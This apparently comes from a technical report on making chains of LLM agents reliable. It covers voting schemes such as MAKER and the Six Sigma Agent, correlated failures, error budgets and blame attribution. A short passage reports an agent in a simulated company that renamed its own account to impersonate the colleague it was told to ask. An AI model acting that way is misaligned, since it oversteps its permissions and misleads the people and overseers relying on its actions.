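Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so restarting from that point would have repeated it. The agents' own attempts at recovery often failed because they changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the error. After a failed check, a stage therefore needs a description of what was wrong, and the restart may have to go back beyond the last checkpoint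 to the plan.

Restarting an agent also doesn't undo the changes it has made outside itself. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back. In other systems, restored agents have repeated actions they had already completed, including payments. None of the 95 runs did any such damage, since nearly all of them only answered questions or wrote programs in isolated environments. The need for a check before an agent pays, sends or deletes something is therefore greater than these runs suggest, however recently the last check took place.

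## Can repeated attempts and voting make a chain reliable?

In voting, several copies of an agent attempt the same step separately, and a program passes on the answer that most of them gave. This requires only a way to compare answers, whereas a checkpoint needs a program, model or person that can tell right work from wrong. Voting works well if the copies' mistakes are independent, and much less well otherwise.

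### Majority voting

Suppose each attempt is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, and a program takes the majority of five. The vote fails if at least three attempts are wrong. There are ten ways to choose which three are wrong, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five, so the chance is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.116%.

Ten such stages succeed 98.8% of the time, compared with 60% without voting, but take five times the work. The formula slightly underestimates the success rate, because three wrong attempts may give three different answers, in which case two correct attempts that agree win the vote.

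### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies this arithmetic to office tasks such as checking invoices. The name comes from a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. A planner splits each task into small actions, and five agents running on different models attempt each one. A program groups answers with similar meanings, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as one answer, and a language model picks the best wording from the largest group. If the vote is contested, the system adds attempts, up to 13.

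The paper's results table lists error rates of 5% for one small model, 0.11% with five votes and 3.4 per million with up to 13 votes. According to an appendix, the voting rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula" used above, so they are calculated rather than measured. The paper doesn't give the number of tasks. Confirming 3.4 errors per million by testing would take about 880,000 actions without a single error.

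The calculation also has problems. The formula gives 1.0 error per million for 13 independent votes, while the 3.4 figure is the standard's target. The system adds attempts only when the first five disagree. With independent 5% errors, at least four of the first five are wrong 30 times per million, and if those wrong answers agree, the system accepts them immediately.

Patel and colleagues report that about 11% of votes were contested, although at a 5% error rate two or more of five attempts would be wrong only 2.3% of the time. This is probably because some actions were much harder than others, or because the program sometimes put equivalent answers in different groups. They also report a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of different model families. By the paper's formula for correlated errors, that correlation alone causes an error rate of about 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 per million.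 Eleven votes could not tolerate any correlation, because 11 independent votes already produce 5.8 errors per million, but the paper concludes that they could tolerate a correlation of 0.99.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and got every move right.

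Each model call receives the procedure, the previous move and the position of every disk, and returns the next move and the new position. A program discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. It doesn't try to repair badly formatted answers, because they often come from confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

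MAKER then collects votes until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes. To see how well this works, suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and the original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the swapped one. Since this holds for every such pair, the right answer wins with probability

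*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of an error-free run. The table shows it for 1,048,575 steps.

| Required lead | 99% of votes right | 99.9% of votes right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

If each vote is correct 99% of the time, raising the required lead by one vote makes an error at a step about 99 times less likely. A chain a hundred times as long therefore needs a lead only about one vote larger to stay as reliable. A required lead of 3 takes an average of 3.06 votes per step, because nearly every step ends after the first three.

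Voting on larger pieces of work is much less efficient, because two answers count as equal only if every move in them matches. If 99% of single moves are right, the paper's formula implies that asking for 100 moves at a time multiplies the total work by about 2.7, and asking for 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

The errors in the actual run were not fully independent. If every step had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps. Both were wrong much more often when the program accepted long answers, especially if it also repaired faulty formats. Discarding suspect answers removed some, but not all, of these shared errors. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the two wrong answers Meyerson and colleagues print for that step, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. The right answer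 eventually pulled ahead, but if that misreading had been more common than the right answer, more votes would have made failure more likely.

### What the puzzle supplied

MAKER benefited from several features of the puzzle that most work lacks. The procedure has only two rules: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A short list describes the complete state, so no step depends on anything an earlier agent might have left out of its message. Each step has one right answer, which a program can match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues could also compute the right moves in advance, measure the model's error rate on a sample and use that rate to choose the lead. They acknowledge that a short program solves the puzzle, and say their aim was to test whether models can carry out instructions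 reliably.

The agents on the financial report have no such procedure, and the complete state for the extraction agent is the whole set of accounts.

In a smaller trial without a ready-made procedure, copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler problems, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted again. With enough votes, they solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, though each problem still had one right answer.

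### Less regular tasks

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same voting rule on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle with less uniform steps. A row of red pieces and a row of blue ones swap places by sliding and jumping. The prompt again contained the strategy and the full board. The solution takes only 195 moves with 13 pieces on each side, but o4-mini with a required lead of 3 votes became unreliable beyond 11 pieces a side.

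The model made almost no mistakes on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few, so extra votes didn't help on those. Its typical mistake was to drop one piece from a long row of red ones, which made the board too short. A program that counts the pieces would catch this, and MAKER's program rejected any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé tested the voting without such a filter, so their comparison may make MAKER's approach look weaker than it is.

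Their own remedy is to look ahead when the first votes on a move disagree. The model predicts the next eight moves, and the system combines predictions that start from the current position with predictions that start one move earlier. This helps because a move that is hard to predict from one starting point can be easy from another. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right in half of the predictions that started at that move, 74% of those that started one move earlier, and all of those that started two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 pieces a side, using about 7 million tokens per puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

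Looking ahead doesn't start if the first votes all agree on a wrong answer. In the longest puzzles this happened so often that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first votes from 17 to 70 for GPT-5.2. They also found that different moves were hard for different models, so a mixture of models might do better, though they didn't test one.

Dividing office work into very small steps can also cause errors. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divided a tax decision among agents in five ways. The two designs with the broadest jobs produced 49 and 56 wrong runs, the two intermediate designs 34 each, and the one with the narrowest jobs 46. In 39 of those 46, the first error came at the last step, where an agent had to reconcile the others' results. Voting on each step would help with those errors only if most copies of that last agent could reconcile the results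 correctly.

### When the likeliest answer is wrong

Voting strengthens whichever answer is already the most common. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that, with unlimited votes, a job succeeds only if the right answer is more likely than any other. Whether voting helps therefore depends on how errors are spread across jobs. Suppose an agent is always right on nine jobs in ten, and on the tenth it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A single attempt fails on 6% of jobs, a vote of five on 6.8%, and unlimited voting on 10%.

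The same paper derives a limit on how much voting can change the average success rate *p* when there are only two possible answers:

2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same job. For an agent that is right 95% of the time, with a correlation of 0.9, unlimited voting can gain at most about one percentage point.

Errors with a common cause also limit how far voting can reduce the error rate. If each attempt is wrong 5% of the time, including 1% of the time when something like an ambiguous table heading makes every attempt wrong, voting cannot bring the error rate below 1%.

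| Votes | Errors independent | 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

If a common cause makes all attempts at a stage fail together 1% of the time, voting can't reduce that stage's error rate below 1%. A chain of ten such stages, with independent common causes, can't succeed more than about 90% of the time. Three votes already provide most of the benefit.

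### How often do copies fail together?

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured joint failure on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored the answers. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to a second, and the team changed only the second agent's model. Each row of the table covers 6,000 tasks, and the brackets show the rate expected if failures were independent.

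| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model (Mistral Small 24B) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% (14.6%) | 59.7% (38.1%) |
| Ministral 8B, from the same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% (19.9%) | 48.1% (29.9%) |
| Gemma 3 12B, from Google | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% (14.0%) | 58.3% (39.2%) |

The same correlation that helps a chain makes a backup less useful. If both agents must succeed, two copies of one model succeed 59.7% of the time, compared with the 38.1% predicted by the product rule, because the second agent mostly fails on tasks where the first has already failed. If only one agent must succeed, the product rule predicts that adding a second copy will cut the failure rate from 39.4% to 14.6%. The actual rate falls only to 36.3%, because the second copy succeeds in just 8% of the cases where the first fails. Even that small gain requires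 someone to know which of the two answers is right.

Some of these joint failures must come from the handoff, since the second agent received the first one's output. But the effect is nearly as strong without a handoff. In a design with three agents that never saw one another's work, two that ran on the same model both failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks where at least one of them failed.

Using a different model reduced the association between failures in every comparison. Choosing that model from a different company did not consistently reduce it further, though Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that it would. They tested only one model of each kind, and Ministral is also weaker than the other two, so this is limited evidence against mixing companies. It is clearer that agents using different models still fail many of the same tasks. Gemma succeeded on 13% of the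 tasks that the first agent failed.

The test's settings may be part of the common cause. They limited every answer to 160 tokens, and a model from Meta returned no text in 1,352 of 2,000 calls under those settings. Such a limit could make several models fail the same long tasks, regardless of their training.

### A guarantee without independence

The limits that don't assume agents fail independently are often useless for agents this unreliable. If four agents must all succeed and each does so 75% of the time, the guaranteed success rate is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better guarantee by also measuring how often pairs and triples of agents succeed on the same jobs. They then consider every joint pattern of success that fits these measurements, allowing for sampling error, and calculate the lowest rate at which all the agents could succeed.

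In a test of four agents on 717 tasks, all four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. Using only the success rates for individual agents and pairs, the method guaranteed a figure of at least 24.6% at 95% confidence. Adding the rates for triples raised this lower bound to 41.2%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the small sample. If the measured rates were exact, pairs alone would place the true figure between 50.8% and 55.7%.

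Assuming a particular form of correlation makes a guarantee look more precise, but the result can be worse than having no guarantee. In a simulation with three agents, the team fitted a standard statistical model to the agents' success rates, individually and in pairs. The simulated data matched the model on those rates, but all three agents succeeded together less often than the model predicted. The model's 95% guarantee held in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and in 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the uncertainty around an estimate that was too high.

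The method is useful when the agents have worked on the same jobs but nobody has run the complete pipeline. A team that can run all the stages on the same jobs doesn't need it. Counting the 717 tasks is enough to give a lower limit of about 50%. The method gives a guarantee about the success of a chain in which every agent must succeed, so it doesn't apply directly to a vote.

### Three agents in a real pipeline

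Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting in the chemicals pipeline by running its last stage, the safety agent, on three different models. Each model read the same saved web pages, and the system kept every hazard code that at least two of them reported. The ranges in the table assume that four in five chemicals carry several codes. These ranges reflect different starting assumptions about the agents but not sampling error, so they are too narrow.

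| Safety agent | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote of all three | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, but GPT-5-mini alone made no errors. A team deciding whether to add voting should compare the vote with its best agent, not the average one. Voting is still useful if the team can't tell in advance which agent is best.

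The vote did so well partly because the two weaker models failed on different chemicals. Gemini's failures all came from one chemical and Qwen's from three others. With so few chemicals, the two models' failures would fall on different ones by chance more than half the time. If both had missed the same code, they would have outvoted GPT-5-mini.

The one failed vote came after a server error had removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining agents then had to agree on every code, and one of them left a code out. The program that combines the answers can therefore be a source of failure too. If it fails with probability *v*, and the agents lose the vote with probability *q*, the whole system fails with probability

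*v* + (1 − *v*)*q*,

which can't be lower than *v*, however many agents vote. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a combining program that failed 5% of the time would bring the lowest estimate for the vote up to 8.3%, about the same as for Gemini alone.

The saved pages all showed the right chemical, so the experiment couldn't measure errors that an earlier stage would pass to all three safety agents, such as a wrong page from the research agent. Running the whole pipeline three times and voting on the final codes could catch such an error, but only if the three searches don't all find the same wrong page.

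## How is an error budget set, divided and enforced?

Suppose the financial report pipeline has grown to five stages that extract figures, calculate ratios, compare the company with its competitors, forecast revenue and write a recommendation. The firm wants 95% of reports to be right, so its error budget is 5 wrong reports in 100. Each stage can then fail on 1% of reports under the worst-case rule, or 1.02% under the product rule.

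An equal split is simple, but it requires the same error rate from every stage, however hard that rate is to reach. For example, a program can check copied figures against the accounts, but nobody has a comparable check for a recommendation.

### Dividing the budget by cost

Suppose the effort needed to bring a stage's error rate down to ε is *a* × ln(1/ε), where *a* differs between stages and ln is the natural logarithm. Each halving of a stage's error rate then takes the same effort, whether from 10% to 5% or from 1% to 0.5%. Adding checks follows roughly this pattern if the checks err independently, because each additional check removes the same fraction of the remaining errors.

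Lowering the error rate by a tiny amount *d* costs about *a* × *d*/ε. If *a*/ε is lower for extraction than for the forecast, the team can tighten extraction slightly, loosen the forecast by the same amount, and save money without changing the total. It can save nothing more once *a*/ε is the same for every stage. With a total budget *B*, the cheapest error rate for stage *i* is therefore

εᵢ = *B* × *a*ᵢ / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ).

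| Stage | *a* | Equal split | Split by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Calculation | 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Comparison | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| Forecast | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| Recommendation | 4 | 1% | 2% |
| Total cost | | 46.1 | 44.7 |

The split by cost saves only 3%. If the recommendation stage were 20 times as expensive to improve as each other stage, the saving would be about 20%. A team therefore doesn't need precise values of *a*, but it should notice a stage that is far more expensive than the rest.

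The same model can also set the total error budget. Suppose the costs in the table are in dollars per report and a wrong report costs the firm $200. Improving a stage is worthwhile until the next small reduction in its error rate costs as much as the harm it prevents, which happens when *a*/ε = 200. This gives the error rates in the last column, which add up to 5%. If a wrong report cost $2,000, the budget would be 0.5%.

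Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, derive nearly the same rule for dividing a fixed number of tokens among agents. In their model, an agent's chance of error falls exponentially as its answer gets longer, and agents fail independently. In their example, which divides 12,000 tokens among five agents, the best division gives about 4,200 tokens to the agent that improves most slowly and 1,300 to the one that improves fastest. Leaving aside errors in reasoning, which the model holds fixed, their numbers imply a 74% success rate, compared with 61% if every agent gets 2,400 tokens. The equal division does worse because it leaves the agent that improves most slowly with a 30% error rate. The numbers are illustrative, though, and longer answers can also be worse, as MAKER's were.

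Liu and colleagues divide the budget by number of steps, so a stage with 40 of a pipeline's 100 steps gets 40% of it. This gives the same split as the cost rule if every step costs the same to improve.

The logarithmic cost stops being realistic when a stage nears the floor that its check's false acceptances set, because more retries no longer help.

### A reserve for what stage tests miss

The split above gives the whole 5% to the stages. Even if each stage stays within its allowance in its own test, the pipeline can exceed 5%, because some failures don't occur in any stage's test. The team could instead hold back 2 percentage points and divide the other 3 in the same proportions, which gives 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.6%, 0.6% and 1.2%. By the cost formula, this makes the stages about 11% more expensive.

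Part of the reserve covers handoffs. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) tested agents on building a database assistant for a business, including finding out what the customer needed. The agents did not always pass on the requirements they discovered. In one set of experiments, the pipeline had a 12-hour limit for training a model. One component also applied the limit to the final run, so another component saved the trained model without evaluating it. Testing the training stage alone would not have revealed this problem.

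Tests of a tool can miss similar problems. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) studies agents that make maintenance decisions using fixed models of welding quality. It concludes that validating the welding model doesn't validate the agent, because the agent's reliability depends on how it gathers and combines the model's outputs.

The rest of the reserve covers shared causes that were absent from the tests, such as a request that names the wrong company, so that every later stage works correctly on the wrong accounts. By contrast, when failures found in the tests overlap, the sum of the error rates overstates the share of reports that fail, because it counts a report twice if two stages fail on it.

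*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) works out how much of this double counting a team can safely subtract. With two stages, the team can subtract the rate at which both fail on the same job. With more stages, subtracting the overlap of every pair can remove too much. If ten stages all fail on the same 2% of jobs, their error rates add up to 20%, but the overlaps of the 45 pairs add up to 90%. Li's rule subtracts the overlaps of only enough pairs to link all the stages without a loop. Ten stages need nine pairs, whose overlaps add up to 18%, and subtracting that from 20% leaves the correct 2%.

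The benefit was small when Li tested a two-stage pipeline that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Each stage returns a set of possible labels and fails if the right one is missing. Certifying the stages separately and subtracting their proven overlap lowered the limit by an average of 0.6%. Counting the jobs on which either stage failed lowered it by 13.7%, but that requires running both stages on the same jobs. Teams will usually do better to keep the overlap as an extra margin than to subtract it.

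The team has to base the size of the reserve on complete runs. A reserve of two points may be far too small, since most models in the strict mathematics pipelines lost more than ten points compared with a single call. If a pipeline loses that much, the team has to repair the handoff, because no division of a 5% budget can cover the loss.

### The price of proof

A stage with a 0.5% error rate would complete 598 runs without a failure only 5% of the time. So 598 clean runs show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.5%. To show that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence, the team needs 2,995 clean runs. The number of clean runs needed is roughly three divided by the error rate.

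Showing that a stage's error rate is within a 0.5% allowance takes 598 runs if none fail and about 950 if one fails. A stage must be much better than its allowance to have a good chance of completing the 598 runs without a failure. With a true error rate of 0.1%, it would do so only 55% of the time.

The runs have to cover different jobs. In the welding study, the agent tended to fail at the same tasks when it repeated them, so running 60 jobs ten times each provides much less evidence than running 600 different jobs once each.

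Proving all five allowances in the table, each with 95% confidence, would take 1,943 stage runs without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that the whole pipeline fails less than 5% of the time takes only 59 runs without a failure, or 181 with at most four, and these runs also include the handoffs between stages. The stage allowances are therefore more useful for designing a pipeline and finding its faults than for proving that it meets its target.

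A new model makes much of this evidence obsolete. If a person needs five minutes to check each result, checking 3,000 results takes 250 hours, more than six weeks of full-time work. If the provider replaces the model every six weeks, the reviewer can't finish in time. A team in this position can't honestly claim a 0.1% error rate for a stage whose results need human review. It can if a program checks the results, because it can then rerun the same test jobs on each new model.

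Another option is to keep the old model. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 deployed systems. Some teams ran old models alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a workflow they had adjusted to the old model's behavior.

The evidence can also fail if the model stays the same but the jobs change. When Li moved a calibrated classifier to network traffic from another dataset, its set of predicted labels never included the right one in any of the 12 tests. In some of these tests, the classifier's best guess was still right up to 78% of the time. The sets were almost always empty, so the team running it would at least have had a clear warning.

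### Risk allowances in a cascade

In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) present CompCRC, a method that gives each stage of a cascade a risk allowance with a statistical guarantee. In a cascade, unlike a chain, a small model answers the question first. If its confidence reaches a set threshold, the user gets that answer and the process stops. Otherwise a larger model tries, and then a still larger one.

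A cascade accepts at most one answer per question, so its overall rate of accepted errors is exactly the sum of the stages' contributions. In a chain, several stages can fail on the same job, so the sum is only an upper limit on the overall failure rate. Adding a stage to a chain creates another place to fail, whereas adding one to a cascade gives difficult questions another chance to be answered.

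Each stage's allowance is a share of all questions, including those that never reach it. If a stage accepts answers to 10 of 100 questions and two of those answers are wrong, its error rate on accepted answers is 20%, but it uses only 2 percentage points of the budget.

To test a stage, the team runs the cascade on *n* new questions and counts the wrong answers that the stage accepts, *m*. The stage passes if (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than its allowance. Adding 1 to both counts allows for one further question, assumed to go wrong. The team uses the cascade only if every stage passes. On average, accepted errors then stay within the total budget, even if the stages' errors are correlated, provided future questions resemble the test questions.

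This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one because it holds only on average. An allowance of 0.5% requires only 199 clean questions, compared with 598 for 95% confidence. The average counts a bad cascade that fails the test and stays out of use as making zero errors. Answers the cascade gives when no stage is confident enough also don't count, although this happened on only three of 900 test questions.

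Sun and colleagues tested three small open models on three benchmarks with a total error budget of 45%, nine times the financial pipeline's. All stages passed. Costs in the table are relative to a simple routing method, which has a cost of 1.

| Benchmark | CompCRC: accuracy | CompCRC: cost | Middle model alone: accuracy | Middle model alone: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
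| GSM8K (word problems) | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

The middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper on every benchmark, so these results don't support using this cascade. The smallest total budgets at which the cascade passed were between 30% and 40%. On MMLU, it accepted wrong answers on about 40% of the certification questions but only 17% of the final test questions. That gap is much too large to be chance, and suggests that the two sets of questions were not alike, although the guarantee requires them to be.

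The stage allowances helped locate problems. With a total budget of 25% on GSM8K, the cascade failed certification even though the stages' test results added up to 18%, because the third stage accepted 11 wrong answers and its allowance permitted only ten. A budget with fixed divisions can therefore reject a system that is well within its total. A team could avoid this by letting stages transfer unused allowance, but it would have to set the transfer rule before looking at the test results.

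### Tracking what the pipeline spends

A firm that produces 1,000 reports a month with a 5% error budget can get 50 of them wrong. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for managing agents in companies, calculates the budget this way and also counts policy breaches, cost overruns and actions beyond an agent's authority against it. The agent may do more by itself while plenty of the budget remains, and people review more of its work as the budget runs down.

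The firm can weight errors by harm if it keeps the budget in dollars. If a typical wrong report costs $200, a budget of 50 wrong reports a month becomes $10,000. A misspelled name might cost $10 and a wrong recommendation $2,000. This works poorly for rare disasters. An error that occurs once in 10,000 reports appears about once in ten months, so in most months it won't count against the budget at all. A single such error should stop the pipeline however much of the budget remains, as with Google's exposed contacts.

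A website usually logs failed requests automatically, but a wrong report looks like any other until someone checks it. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of the month's 1,000 reports and finds five wrong. The best estimate is 50 wrong reports for the month, which would exactly use up the budget, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 113.

Small samples also make alarms slow. If the error rate is 5%, a sample of 100 reports will contain 11 or more wrong ones only about 1% of the time, so 11 is a reasonable alarm threshold. If the rate doubles to 10%, this alarm goes off only 42% of the time. With a sample of 300 reports and a threshold of 25, the alarm goes off about 85% of the time at the doubled rate.

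### Which stage should pay?

GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets for Stage Groups* counts slow and failed operations against the product group responsible for them. (A "stage group" at GitLab is a team, not a pipeline stage.) This is fairly easy in ordinary software because each operation has a known owner. It is harder in an agent pipeline, where a wrong sentence in the recommendation may come from a mistake made during extraction.

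Tracing an error to a stage is easy if every stage's output has a known right answer, as in Barrak's multiple-choice pipeline. Most failures that the pipeline couldn't recover from began with the planner. As planner, GPT-4o introduced an error in 11% of cases on the easiest of three question sets and 40% on the hardest.

When only the final result has a known right answer, finding the component that caused an error requires reading the logs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can do this. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs of three agent systems, with complete records of what each component received and produced. Experts marked the responsible component and the step at which failure became inevitable. An agent that searched these records and had the correct answer to the original task identified the right component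 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the descriptions of the system, its accuracy fell to 54% for components and 17% for steps. Rerunning parts of the job to test possible causes raised step accuracy to only 33.3%.

Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where one agent plans the work and directs the others. Attribution found the right step for 8% of errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Yet most of its failures began early. In the other two systems, accuracy was about the same throughout the run.

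Errors of this size can make a budget unfair. Suppose attribution names the right stage 66% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. If the whole pipeline fails on 5% of reports and extraction causes failures on 0.3%, extraction will be charged with about 0.6%. That exceeds its allowance of 0.5%, mainly because it includes failures that other stages caused. A stage that causes 60% of all failures would still stand out, with 43% of the charges. Automatic attribution is therefore good enough to decide where to look first, but not to enforce allowances of half a percent.

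Newer methods do better on a different collection of failures. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used the results of which others, then traces suspicious steps forward and backward. In one run, a search agent found the right table of films, but another agent overlooked an entry and counted five films instead of six. *DeFA* correctly identified the second agent as the source of the error. With three recent models, it found the exact step in 49% to 53% of 184 failures on the benchmark Who&When, and the right agent in 69% to 72%. On a newer benchmark with deliberately inserted errors, it found the step 76% to 80% of the time, possibly because planted errors are easier to trace than natural ones.

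Better tools can't settle every case, because some depend on a convention for assigning blame. Suppose the extraction agent invents a figure and a checking agent fails to notice. Chen and colleagues count the error against the checking agent, because the run could still have been saved until then. Under that rule, an extraction agent that invents many figures can appear to stay within its budget. Counting only the first error instead would hide the fact that the check is useless. A team that wants to improve both agents should record the invented figure and the missed check separately. *POIROT* (2026) also allows for several faulty components in a run, and its benchmark gives credit only for a complete and correct list of them.

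For a small pipeline, the most reliable method may be to save every stage's output and have a person examine a random sample of the failures. If the extraction agent followed its instructions, the person should count a loss such as the missing footnote about the financial year against the reserve.

### Do teams use error budgets for agents?

There is little public evidence that teams run agent pipelines with error budgets, though software for doing so exists. Microsoft (2026) has released a toolkit for agents with a package called Agent SRE, which includes error budgets and "circuit breakers" that cut off a failing component. Its public description also lists alerts for when an agent is using up its error budget too fast. Neither the release nor the description is evidence that a team has run a pipeline this way, or that doing so improved it.

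*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes the closest documented case, software that has connected language models to a personal assistant since March 2026. The system is small, running about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac. It monitors service level objectives, which is only part of what an error budget requires. Despite 4,286 automated tests, 22 incident reports had been published by June.

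The teams that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 mostly controlled risk by means other than error budgets. Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge their work. Teams also restricted agents to reading data or required approval for important actions. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no set of test tasks with expected answers, so they had no component scores for setting each stage's budget.

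In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in 157 open-source agent projects. Most had some form of approval or authorization for risky actions, but few tested for failures that develop over several uses of a tool.
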